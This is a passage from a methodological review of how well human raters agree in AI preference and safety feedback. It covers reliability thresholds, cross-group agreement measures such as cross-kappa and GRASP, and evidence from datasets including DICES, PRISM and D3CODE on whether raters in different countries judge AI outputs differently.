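Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, checked the Spearman-Brown formula on WordSim-353, a benchmark of 353 word pairs. Thirteen people had rated how similar the words in each pair are, and researchers only ever use the average rating. Wong and Paritosh collected two new rounds of 13 ratings per pair. Single ratings from the two rounds had an alpha of 0.574, but averages of 13 had an alpha of 0.940. The formula predicted this increase closely from just two ratings per pair.

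Wong and Paritosh define k-rater reliability as the agreement between repeated panels of k raters. They want researchers to report it alongside the reliability of single ratings, which describes the labelling process, because k-rater reliability describes the data that people actually use. They know of no formula for calculating it for majority votes, so developers who use those would have to repeat the collection or simulate a repeat by resampling. They leave open whether the usual reliability cutoffs should apply to averages.

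Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Cohere relied on this distinction in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, a study of search results. They had 46 contractors grade how well documents answered a query, from 0 to 4. Alpha for single grades was 0.571, which the researchers acknowledge is below Krippendorff's standard, and which is below even his lower threshold. They therefore used the average of at least three grades per document, which had a reliability of 0.802, just above the higher threshold.

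The formula treats raters as interchangeable draws from one pool, but an average can be highly reproducible and still depend on who is in that pool. If three quarters of the raters in the two-country dataset come from A, a randomly drawn rater gives A's judgment on a contested item 75% of the time. These judgments look the same as those of raters who err a quarter of the time, and a majority of 15 raters sides with A about 98% of the time. A second panel recruited the same way would reproduce almost every label, but a panel with three quarters of its raters from B would reverse all 20 contested ones.

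*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that the usual training process assumes that combining the judgments of people who disagree recovers the true signal. On the contested items, that assumption fails no matter how many raters are added, and developers would not see this from a high k-rater reliability.

### Agreement in preference data

Developers often cannot calculate agreement because, as *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) notes, very few public datasets have several judgments per item. Agreement can be far below both thresholds when researchers measure it without first removing difficult items.

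de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, asked three people to judge each of 1,000 pairs from a well-known dataset of comparisons. Alpha was 0.25, the same as for raters who err a quarter of the time. The participants had to uncover the text with their mouse, which let the researchers see what they read. Raters who disagreed had read slightly more slowly than those who agreed (338 against 315 milliseconds per word) and had covered about the same share of the text. Raters who went back and forth between the two answers also disagreed more often. Close decisions explain this better than carelessness does, though the mouse tracking made reading less natural.

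In *PADMÉ* (2026), a project on judging the programs that evaluate AI agents, three people compared 150 pairs and were unanimous on 77, with an alpha of 0.350. Alpha rose only to 0.383 on the pairs that passed the project's filters. Agreement between two raters ranged from a kappa of 0.12 to 0.63, so the result of a two-rater test would have depended heavily on which two the researchers picked.

People often disagree even with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first found one answer much better and 59% when they had found it slightly better. If chance agreement is 50%, the overall rate corresponds to an agreement coefficient of 0.36. Two people with identical tastes and this much inconsistency could not expect to agree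 with each other more often than each agrees with themselves, so they would fall short of even the lower threshold. Ten participants are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

A strict threshold would exclude all of these datasets. Developers who insist on one usually have to narrow the question or remove items. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark that covers text, images and sound, did both. It gave raters an explicit criterion for each comparison and removed 38% of the samples, 23% because the criterion was too vague or too specific and 15% because raters could not agree. Alpha among its raters, a small group of PhD students, was 0.701.

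*HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a higher figure, a kappa of 0.890 overall and more than 0.8 in each subset, including the multilingual one. This kappa can't be compared directly with the alphas above because it gives more weight to larger disagreements, and it measures agreement after the dataset's makers had filtered out disagreement. The multilingual figure reflects agreement between countries only if raters from different countries judged the same items.

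Filtering out items that raters disagree on removes some kinds of items more than others. Zhang and colleagues found that raters often disagreed about the format of an answer, whether the model should refuse a request on safety grounds, and which of two refusals was better. A dataset without such items would pass the threshold more easily. But the language model would still have to choose a format and decide when to refuse, and the reward model would have been trained on few human judgments about either.

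### Where a threshold helps

The case for thresholds is strongest for tasks in which the instructions are supposed to determine the answer. As Artstein (2017) explains in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, researchers have no set of correct labels to check the raters against, so they check whether different raters can reproduce the labels. If the raters cannot, there is no reason to expect the labels to be correct, so the researchers revise the instructions and test again until agreement is high enough. A single rater can then label the remaining items. Reliability is necessary for the labels to be correct, but reproducible labels can still be wrong.

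Much feedback for AI includes questions such as whether an answer cites the source it was told to use or whether code does what the user asked. On these questions, a threshold set in advance keeps a team from explaining away a bad result. *HelpSteer2* involved supervising about 1,000 people or more, and its first ratings of helpfulness had a weighted kappa of only 0.465. After the contractor had at least two people review every rating, in addition to automated checks, kappa rose to 0.706. Without an agreement figure, there would have been no simple way to tell how much the first ratings needed this work. However, the increase alone does not show how much of it came from correcting mistakes and how much from removing differences of opinion.

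A single agreement figure for a whole dataset can hide very low agreement on part of it. Artstein describes a study in which four people rated the coherence of replies from a conversational character. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.786 overall. It was 0.794 for replies that addressed the user's question, but 0.097, barely better than chance, for evasive replies, which made up about half the data. The raters could tell direct replies from evasive ones but could not reliably rank the evasive ones. Similarly, a dataset that mixes factual questions with questions about family duties could pass a threshold even if agreement on the family questions were close to zero.

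Passing a threshold also doesn't rule out errors that all raters share. *Evaluating large language models for pharmacotherapy simulations*, a study with three expert reviewers, set 0.80 as the alpha for strong agreement but cautioned that this did not rule out a shared bias. If raters in A and B all favour confident answers, whether or not the answers are accurate, that shared preference raises alpha.

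### Deriving a threshold from the error it permits

Researchers who can say how much error they will tolerate can calculate their own threshold instead of using a customary one. Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, did this for a task in which people watched a video of someone moving blocks between two compartments and recorded when the person grasped and released each block. Three experts supplied 300 measurements, and the researchers averaged their results to get a reference. They then simulated 49 kinds of evaluator by adding systematic and random errors, each from zero to six video frames, to the reference. They repeated the simulation 100 times.

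Every simulated evaluator had an alpha of at least 0.854 against the reference, so all of them would have passed the usual threshold of 0.8, including some whose total time was wrong by as much as 39%. The researchers wanted to keep the error below 12% and found that this required an alpha of 0.985. They tried this threshold on five trained people, all with alphas above 0.9, and it excluded one whose error was large. Systematic and random error both lowered alpha, but systematic error accounted for almost all of the error in the totals, with a correlation of 0.997, while random error cancelled out and had practically no effect on them.

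Suppose a developer wants majority votes to give the right label for 95% of balanced yes/no items, and the raters err independently. If each rater's error rate is e, alpha for single judgments is (1 − 2e)², and the required alpha depends on the number of raters per item.

| Raters per item | Highest tolerable error rate per rater | Alpha needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 13.5% | 0.53 |
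| 5 | 18.9% | 0.39 |
| 15 | 30% | 0.16 |

The conventional threshold of 0.80 is about right for a developer who collects one judgment per item and much too strict for one who collects 15. But the calculation requires a correct answer for every item, and for the contested items in the two-country dataset, the developer would first have to decide which country's judgment counts as correct. If it is B's, a panel with three quarters of its raters from A will be wrong more often as it gets larger.

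## Separating disagreement within groups from disagreement between them

A developer has to find out whether any items are contested between populations before deciding whose judgment counts on them. A single alpha for all raters cannot show this, but the same judgments can if the developer has recorded each rater's country. The developer calculates alpha within each population and agreement between populations, checks whether random regroupings of the same raters would give similar figures, and then repeats the comparison for each type of item.

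Measuring agreement within and between countries is enough to tell apart the two imaginary datasets that shared an alpha of 0.80. In the first, the countries contradict each other on 20 of 100 answers. Two raters from the same country never disagree, so alpha within each country is 1. Two raters from different countries disagree on 20% of the answers. If each country accepts about half of the answers, chance alone would produce 50% disagreement, so agreement between the countries is 1 − 0.20/0.50, or 0.60. In the second dataset, where everyone errs at random, raters disagree as often within countries as between them, so both figures are 0.80.

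### Cross-replication reliability

Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, give a general formula for agreement between two groups of raters, X and Y, who judge the same items. They call it cross-kappa:

κ_x = 1 − d_o(X, Y) / d_e(X, Y)

As in alpha, d_o is the observed disagreement and d_e is the expected disagreement, calculated with the same distances, but each pair contains one judgment from X and one from Y. With unordered categories and one judgment per item in each group, cross-kappa equals Cohen's kappa. Wong and colleagues based it on kappa because they expected two populations to use the categories at different rates. Cross-kappa therefore shares kappa's weakness of partly discounting disagreement that arises because one country is more lenient than another.

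Cross-kappa is low when two countries hold different views, but also when the raters in either country are inconsistent. To separate these cases, the researchers divide it by the geometric mean of the reliability within each group (IRR, for inter-rater reliability):

normalised κ_x = κ_x / √(IRR_X × IRR_Y)

The normalisation is adapted from a correction that Charles Spearman published in 1904 for correlations weakened by measurement error. A normalised value of 1 means that raters from different groups agree as well as the consistency within each group permits. For the two imaginary datasets, the normalised values are 0.60/1 = 0.60 and 0.80/0.80 = 1.

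Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur made about four million judgments of facial expressions in the same videos, choosing from 30 emotions on the same platform. Three of the comparisons show very different patterns.

| Emotion and cities | Within the first city | Within the second city | Between cities | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
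| Contentment, Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 | 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Awe, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |

For sadness, agreement between the cities is nearly as high as agreement within them. A developer could merge these labels and lose little, although a content analyst would discard them because agreement is below 0.667. The case for merging is stronger when agreement is high both within and between populations.

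The labels for contentment show a pattern that should stop a developer from pooling. Raters within each city agree moderately well, but a label from Mexico City does not help predict one from Kuala Lumpur. Kuala Lumpur is the exception, since Mexico City and Budapest have a normalised value of 0.85 for the same emotion. The reason is not clear from the figures, but raters in Kuala Lumpur may read faces differently or understand the word differently.

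Agreement on awe is low everywhere. Most of the disagreement is between people in the same city, so training a separate model for each city would not remove it. The normalised value of 0.69 suggests that the cities' ratings tend in the same direction, but it is sensitive to small changes in reliability, and would rise to 0.82 if reliability within each city were 0.10 instead of 0.12. Low agreement both within and between populations can also hide a division that the developer didn't record. If older and younger raters disagree in the same way in every country, comparing countries will not reveal it.

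### GRASP and random regroupings

*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) uses the same two quantities. In-group cohesion is the agreement among members of a group, and cross-group cohesion is the agreement between members and everyone else. The group association index is in-group cohesion divided by cross-group cohesion. An index of 1 means raters agree with outsiders as much as with their own group. In the dataset with 20 contested answers, the index is 1/0.60, or 1.67, for both countries.

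The index can exceed 1 even when groups hold the same views. Suppose raters in A are more careful than raters in B, with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.40, but the groups have the same average opinions. Agreement between them would then be about √(0.80 × 0.40), or 0.57. The index would be 1.41 for A and 0.71 for B, while normalised cross-kappa would be 1. Developers comparing two countries should calculate the index for both. If both values are above 1, the countries differ in their judgments. If one is above 1 and the other below, the cause may be only a difference in consistency.

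Any division of raters into groups produces some difference between the groups by chance. Prabhakaran and colleagues measure how much by shuffling the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculating the figures many times. If very few shuffles give a result as extreme as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The shuffling keeps each rater's judgments together because someone who is strict about one conversation will probably be strict about others.

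On the question about the job abroad, eight of ten raters in A preferred x, but only three of ten in B did. If developers applied the same procedure and divided these 20 people into two groups of ten at random, a gap of five votes or more would appear about 7% of the time. A split this large on one item is therefore weak evidence that two countries differ, and developers need many items to establish a difference.

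Prabhakaran and colleagues tested GRASP on part of the dataset described in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). The dataset contains ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In one part, 173 raters in the United States and India rated 990 conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. In the other, 123 raters, all in the United States, rated a separate set of 350 conversations, and the researchers removed 19 raters for poor work. The GRASP test used ratings from the remaining 104, so its results concern groups within the United States and do not compare the United States with India.

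| Group | Raters | In-group alpha | Cross-group agreement | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| All Latine raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Groups defined by age or gender alone did not differ significantly from random groups, but some defined by both race and gender did. White men were cohesive largely because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Prabhakaran and colleagues interpret the low index for Asian women as a sign that the group contains subgroups that agree more with outsiders, though inconsistent rating would also lower the index.

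The index doesn't show how low all of these alphas are. Even among Latine women, the most cohesive group in the table, alpha is only 0.24, so most disagreement is between individuals in the same group. When the researchers applied GRASP to offensiveness ratings from eight world regions, the index reached 1.36, but alpha within a region never exceeded 0.15. An index well above 1 therefore doesn't mean that a separate signal for the group would describe its members well.

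### Differences by type of item

Overall figures can also hide a sharp disagreement about one kind of item. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García et al., 2023) gives an example from the American part of DICES. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replies cheerfully that it will be there when the user returns. Seventy percent of Black raters called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. Across the whole dataset, however, race on its own made no clear difference to safety ratings.

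Homan and colleagues reached that conclusion with a multilevel model, which estimates separate effects for each rater, conversation and group. This keeps one very strict rater or one shocking conversation from being mistaken for a group difference. When they added experts' assessments of how harmful each conversation was, they found that South Asian and Indigenous raters responded especially strongly to the degree of harm. The gap between groups' ratings is therefore different for mild and severe content.

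Which groups disagree also depends on the kind of harm. In a study of AI-generated images, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), younger raters noticed bias in images that Generation X and expert raters did not flag. Women found violence in several images where men and experts did not.

A developer with feedback from A and B could calculate agreement separately for factual questions, requests that the model might refuse, and questions about family duties. If only the family questions show high agreement within countries and low agreement between them, the developer can still pool the feedback on the other items. The useful comparison is between within-country and between-country alpha for the same type of item, because alpha also depends on how much the items differ.

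### Different uses of the same scale

Raters in two countries can agree completely about which answers are better and still produce an alpha below the 0.800 threshold. Suppose large panels of equal size rate three answers. Everyone in country A gives them 3, 4 and 5, and everyone in country B gives them 2, 3 and 4. Raters from the same country never differ and raters from different countries always differ by one point, so the average squared difference between two ratings of the same answer is 0.5. The average squared difference between two ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset is 1.83. Interval alpha is therefore 1 − 0.5/1.83, or about 0.73. Subtracting each country's mean (4 for A and 3 for B) turns both sets of ratings into −1, 0 and 1, which raises alpha to 1.

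Cross-kappa is 0.57 here, both before and after normalisation, and real disagreement about the answers could equally produce that value. But the correlation between the two countries' average ratings is 1. In the data from the three cities, normalised cross-kappa and the corrected correlation between average ratings were almost interchangeable. A wide gap between the two measures suggests that the groups use the scale differently.

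The shift does little harm if every answer has the same mix of raters, because the pooled averages of 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 keep the answers in the right order. But if only raters in country A score the middle answer and only raters in country B score the best one, both answers get a 4. Comparisons avoid this problem, since raters in both countries would pick the same answer from each pair.

Subtracting the means is safe only if A's higher ratings come from a habit of scoring higher. If raters in A actually think all three answers are better than raters in B do, the correction would erase a real difference. The developer needs measurement invariance, meaning that people who hold the same opinion of an answer give it the same score whichever group they belong to. The developer cannot tell from the three sets of ratings whether this holds. Anchor items can help, such as answers with a planted arithmetic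 error that raters in both countries should consider equally bad. If B also scores those a point lower, stricter scoring becomes the more likely explanation.

Rasch models, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, estimate such habits for each rater. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a version for raters who answer several questions about each text. With s for a rater's severity, the odds of choosing response k over the next lower response k − 1 are:

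log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − s − τ_k

Here θ is the text's position on whatever the questions measure, δ is the difficulty of the question, and τ_k is the added difficulty of response k. In the example above, the three answers would have the same θ in both countries, and raters in B would have a higher s. Rasch researchers treat poor fit between the data and the model as evidence of a problem with the raters, the questions or the idea being measured, rather than as a reason to adjust the model.

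A further term lets severity depend on the content, which can distinguish a country that is strict about everything from one that is strict only about family matters. Sachdeva and Boudol applied this to nine language models that rated hate speech, using a scale calibrated on more than 11,000 human raters. Of 126 combinations of a model and a targeted group, 82 needed a significant adjustment. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity predicted. The models' answers to a question about violence had an alpha of 0.758 even though the steps of the response scale were out of order, so a good alpha does not show that raters use a scale as intended.

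Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) object in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* that models of this type place everyone on one common scale and treat whatever doesn't fit as error, which may include a group's distinct view of harm. They add that differences in how people use the scale are often too complicated for a simple shift to capture. For each score a group gives, they propose checking what share of the items given that score a reference group considers unsafe. If the two groups see severity alike, that share should rise with every step up the scale.

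As East Asian raters' scores for AI-generated images went from 1 to 3 on a scale of 0 to 4, the share of images that experts considered unsafe did not rise consistently. Yet groups of East Asian raters distinguished safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups did. Subtracting a mean would not fix this, because the difference lies in the spacing of the middle scores. The results also depended on the reference. Latine and East Asian groups had the weakest results when Mishra and colleagues compared them with experts, but groups of Black raters had the weakest when the reference was the other lay raters. Developers who correct one country's ratings to match another's are also choosing a reference.

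### Repeat judgments by the same rater

Asking raters to judge the same answer twice shows whether they hold firm views, which none of these comparisons does. Suppose 60% of judgments of an answer are "acceptable". If every rater is undecided and accepts it with a probability of 60%, two raters agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and a rater who judges it twice gives the same judgment both times equally often. If 60% of raters always accept it and 40% always reject it, two raters still agree 52% of the time, but each rater always repeats their own judgment.

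Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 people label 200 texts for four tasks, such as deciding whether a post was offensive, and label them again two weeks later. They chose texts on which earlier raters had disagreed. Participants disagreed with one another 33.3% of the time and contradicted their own earlier label 25.8% of the time. If the repeats were independent, stable differences between people account for the remaining 7.5 points, less than a quarter of the disagreement. The true share may be lower, because participants who remembered their earlier labels would look more consistent than they were.

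Developers can extend this calculation to countries. If the votes on the job abroad reflect the two populations, two raters from the same country differ 37% of the time on average, and two from different countries differ 62% of the time. If raters also reverse their own judgment 20% of the time, the 62% consists of 20 points of instability, 17 points of stable differences between people in the same country, and 25 points of difference between the countries. Separate signals for A and B could remove only those 25 points.

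A rater may repeat a judgment for reasons other than their values. Someone who misunderstands a translated word, for example, will probably misunderstand it again two weeks later. Abercrombie and colleagues expected raters to disagree with each other on subjective items but repeat their own answers. On ambiguous items, they expected little agreement either between raters or between one rater's repeated answers. Two experts classified the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but they often disagreed, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47 for the four tasks. Their final classifications were not significantly related to the participants' agreement. Repeating the questions can show that a disagreement is stable, but developers still have to ask raters for their reasons to learn whether it reflects their values.

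### Confounds

Translation is one confound, because its effects can look like a national difference in taste. DICES avoided this by showing English conversations to raters in both the United States and India, which limited its Indian raters to people who read English well. Having bilingual raters in population B judge some answers in each language can show how much of a gap comes from the translation.

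Two groups' ratings can also differ because the groups rated different items. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), a medical chatbot called AMIE diagnosed more accurately in 67 scenarios with patient actors in Canada than in 82 scenarios in India. The researchers reran 40 of the scenarios in the other country and found about the same performance in both places, which suggests that the Indian scenarios were harder. However, a program scored the repeated scenarios, so this did not directly test whether specialists in the two countries grade differently.

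In DICES, Homan and colleagues found larger differences between phases of data collection than between demographic groups. South Asian raters were nearly six times as likely to report a conversation as unsafe in the third phase as in the first (63% against 11%). But the third phase used new conversations and recruited only in the United States, while the first included raters in India, so the increase could come from the conversations, the country or the individual raters. The researchers also excluded 31 raters after checking for suspicious behaviour, and one warning sign was disagreeing unusually often with other raters. A check like this is more likely to flag raters from a country that supplies few of them.

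Small groups limit what random regrouping can show. With three raters from each country, there are only ten ways to divide the six into two groups of three, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance 10% of the time. With four raters from each country, there are 35 ways, and that probability can fall to about 3%. The high index for White men in GRASP is based on nine people, and the findings about Indigenous raters are based on ten.

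Developers who make many comparisons will find differences where none exist. Ten countries form 45 pairs, and testing each pair on five types of item requires 225 tests. At the usual 5% level, about 11 would be significant by chance alone. Prabhakaran and colleagues limited the number of combinations they examined and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which controls the expected share of false discoveries. Of their alpha-based results for DICES, only two remained significant after the correction: the index for White men and the unusually high agreement of Latine women with everyone else. A developer who finds a gap between two countries can check it by having new raters from both judge new items of the same type.

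## How far raters in different countries disagree about AI outputs

On the question about the job abroad, 80% of raters in Country A and 30% in Country B preferred answer x. Expressing this gap as a share of the variation in judgments makes it easier to compare with real ones. If each vote for x counts as 1 and each vote for y as 0, the mean over both countries is 0.55 and the variance is 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.2475. Each country's mean is 0.25 away from the overall mean, which contributes 0.25², or 0.0625, to that variance. About a quarter of the variation is therefore between the countries. The rest is between people in the same country, or in votes that the same person might reverse on another day.

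When raters judge many items, their ratings vary for more reasons. Some answers get higher ratings from almost everyone, and some people, or whole countries, rate every answer generously. General generosity has little effect when raters compare answers, so a country's distinctive view of particular answers matters most for pooling. Researchers can isolate that view only if people in several countries judge the same items.

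### The largest collections

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers from 75 countries through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants. They asked each person to hold six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about the person's values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Participants wrote their own messages, so each answer has a rating from only one person. This makes it hard to tell whether ratings differ between countries because people prefer different answers or because they asked about different things.

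Kirk and colleagues compare regions by ranking the models. Relative to the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 falls four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model falls seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model rises seven in Africa. But when they drew repeated random samples of 100 participants, preference was spread fairly evenly over the top ten models, so some regional shifts could be due to chance. The paper's main text doesn't give the share of variation that lies between countries.

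In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) studied ratings of social media comments rather than AI outputs. They recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries through an online survey panel and grouped the countries into eight regions. Each person rated 40 English comments for offensiveness on a five-point scale. At least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments.

| Region | Agreement within the region | Agreement with other regions | Difference |
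|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| North America | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Western Europe | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Arab Culture | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Oceania | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Indian Cultural Sphere | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Sinosphere | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much each source contributes to the variation in ratings, which Davani and colleagues don't calculate. Agreement across regions reflects what people everywhere see in a comment. Any extra agreement within a region reflects views its members share with one another but not with outsiders. For Sub-Saharan Africa, about 10% of the variation comes from the comments, 4% from the region's distinctive views of particular comments, and 86% from individual differences and inconsistent rating. In two regions, the share from distinctive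 regional views is close to zero.

The estimate assumes that ratings vary by the same amount in every region, and it leaves out any general tendency to find everything more offensive. The share for the comments would probably be higher in an ordinary sample, because Davani and colleagues deliberately favoured comments that earlier raters had disagreed on.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey for Meta with far better national samples. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India) and matched them to the population by age, gender, education and region. Participants read everyday requests, such as how to become a better public speaker, and chose the best of four answers. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. Of the other three,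 two expressed opposing values and one balanced them. Each person saw 20 of the 60 prompts, mostly in the local language.

Most of the prompts in the survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues used two value dimensions: traditional versus secular values, and security versus self-expression. These dimensions explain much of the difference between countries in the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey. In their own survey, Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that preferences varied widely within every country, but the dimensions did not explain differences between countries. They suspect this is because the prompts were everyday and non-political.

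Participants chose the default answer at clearly different rates across countries: 61% in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The main analysis excludes these choices. The cause of the difference is uncertain. Americans may like the model's usual style more, or some participants in India may have answered carelessly, which would pull their rate toward the 25% expected from random choices.

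Even so, country explains little of the variation in these choices. If the five countries count equally, differences between them account for only 3% of the variation, by the same calculation used for the job abroad. An American and an Indian would differ on whether to choose the default about 53% of the time, compared with 47% for two people who are both American or both Indian.

*Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) found similarly small effects when listeners in three countries rated songs made from four prompts. Every effect involving country was statistically significant, but none accounted for more than 3% of the variation that remained after setting the other effects aside. With thousands of ratings, even small differences become significant. Songs made from the same prompt received nearly the same ratings.

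Meta also released the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, hired through a data-labelling platform. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the dataset records who made each judgment. The paper's main text doesn't estimate how much of the variation in judgments comes from differences between countries, between people and between prompts, but other researchers could do so for any prompts that people in several countries judged.

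For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four answers to each prompt. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. People agreed with this model about 80% of the time. That figure measures support for the company's rules as one model interprets them, and OpenAI gives no results by country.

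*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) later released about 15,000 criteria that participants in this survey had written or rated for 986 prompts. It also used these criteria to score new answers. Both returning participants and a new group of 297 people from 31 countries preferred the higher-scoring answer in slightly over 60% of comparisons. The criteria therefore predicted individual choices about as well in the more international group as among the people who supplied them, but poorly in both. Again, the paper reports no results by country.

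### Facts, offence, politics and religion

People seem to agree most about accuracy, although the evidence is indirect. Before their conversations, PRISM participants rated how important various qualities were to them. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Alignment with their values averaged only 54, with a standard deviation of 26. In OpenAI's survey, participants largely supported the rules on expressing uncertainty and on objectivity. Neither result shows whether people in different countries would call the same answer correct. People can dispute even a date, such as that of Malaysia's independence.

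Offensiveness divides people much more, but not always along regional lines. Davani and colleagues took the majority vote in each of the eight regions and calculated the standard deviation of these votes for each comment. The standard deviation averaged 0.47 for comments that mention social groups, such as Muslims or transgender people, 0.41 for the general sample and 0.31 for comments with moral language. The maximum is 0.5, when yes/no votes split evenly, so the regions appear to be deeply divided over comments that mention social groups.

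However, a majority of three raters is unstable. If people in every region were evenly split over a comment, each regional majority would be a coin toss, and the standard deviation would still average about 0.46. The result is good evidence that comments about social groups provoke disagreement, but much of that disagreement could be between raters in the same region.

The safety comparisons between groups from DICES mostly concern people within the United States. OpenAI's participants disagreed with its rules mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Developers could reasonably look for national differences on these subjects first, but the published figures don't show whether any exist.

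Disagreement about religion and politics is also hard to measure, because raters can only choose among the answers they see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if every answer is secular, their choices cannot reveal that difference.

When the researchers drew four answers independently from a model, only 15% of the sets, on average across models, included an answer with traditional values. When they asked the model to write four answers together that reflected diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. PRISM's opening answers were drawn independently, so its ratings may understate disagreement about religion and tradition. In the World Values Survey, answers to direct questions about God, abortion and national pride differ substantially between countries.

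Social reactions to chatbots also vary by country, sometimes only in overall level. *CompanionSim* (2026) had people in four countries rate chatbots with and without companion-like behaviour on qualities such as likability. Ratings were highest in Nigeria and did not differ between the United States and the United Kingdom, but people's reactions to the companion-like behaviour did not differ significantly between countries. If that holds, pooling comparisons across countries would lose little here, but pooling scores could make a chatbot look better simply because more Nigerians had rated it.

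Countries sometimes fall into groups whose people respond to AI similarly. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports two clusters of countries that differed in how humanlike people found a chatbot. These ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with a country's cultural distance from the United States, which was not statistically significant. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) compares attitudes to emotional support from AI in seven countries. People in the United Kingdom and the United States were more favourable than people in mainland Europe, while Germany, France and Spain did not differ significantly from one another. These are attitudes, not ratings of answers, but they suggest that a developer might be able to merge feedback from some countries and still need to keep feedback from others separate.

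### Fair averages and accurate individuals

Those who think pooling is unfair can point out that a regional difference may account for a small share of the variation in individual ratings but a large share of the variation in average ratings. Suppose 100 people in Sub-Saharan Africa rated each comment in D3CODE. Averaging their ratings would reduce the variation from individual differences from 86 parts to 0.86, but would leave the 10 parts from the comments and the 4 parts from the region's distinctive view. That view would then account for 27% of the variation in the region's average ratings. A reward model trained on many judgments learns something close to an average, so it could learn this difference if it were trained on the region's data separately. In an equal pool of all eight regions, the region's view would have a weight of only one eighth.

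The differences are also unlikely to result from chance in how the researchers grouped the raters. Raters in North America, Sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe agreed with others in their region more, relative to their agreement with raters elsewhere, than they would have in random groups, even after correction for multiple tests.

The opposing argument is that a national signal would still misdescribe many people. In Meta's survey, someone guessing whether a participant chose the default answer would be right 51% of the time if they knew only the overall rate, and 57% if they also knew the participant's country. Davani and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Joni Salminen and others whose title makes the same point about hate speech: *Online hate interpretation varies by country, but more by individual*.

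Raters also disagree within countries. In PRISM's American sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of receiving the highest rating when participants saw it with three others. In *CulturalFrames* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, agreement on the overall score (alpha) was only 0.06 to 0.14 within individual countries. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) lists gender and education alongside cultural region as the characteristics most consistently associated with people's wishes. When Davani and colleagues grouped raters by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values, one of the six groups had an agreement of 0.18, higher than in any region.

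People who know a culture well don't necessarily agree about it. *Whose Norms?* (2026) asked people in several countries to respond to scenarios set in their own country and elsewhere. The scenario's country was a better predictor than the respondent's country of whether a respondent followed the local culture. Respondents from the same country agreed least with each other about scenarios set in that country. A developer who collects feedback from Brazilians on Brazilian customs may therefore find more disagreement than one who asks them about customs abroad.

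The two arguments concern different uses of the data. A developer choosing a default answer for each country needs to know the national averages, and small differences in how likely individuals are to like an answer can change which answer wins. A developer predicting one user's preferences gains little from knowing the user's nationality. For everyday requests, the evidence supports the second argument more. On religion, family and politics, where national differences are most plausible, these studies provide too little evidence to dismiss the first.

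### Panels, English and small national samples

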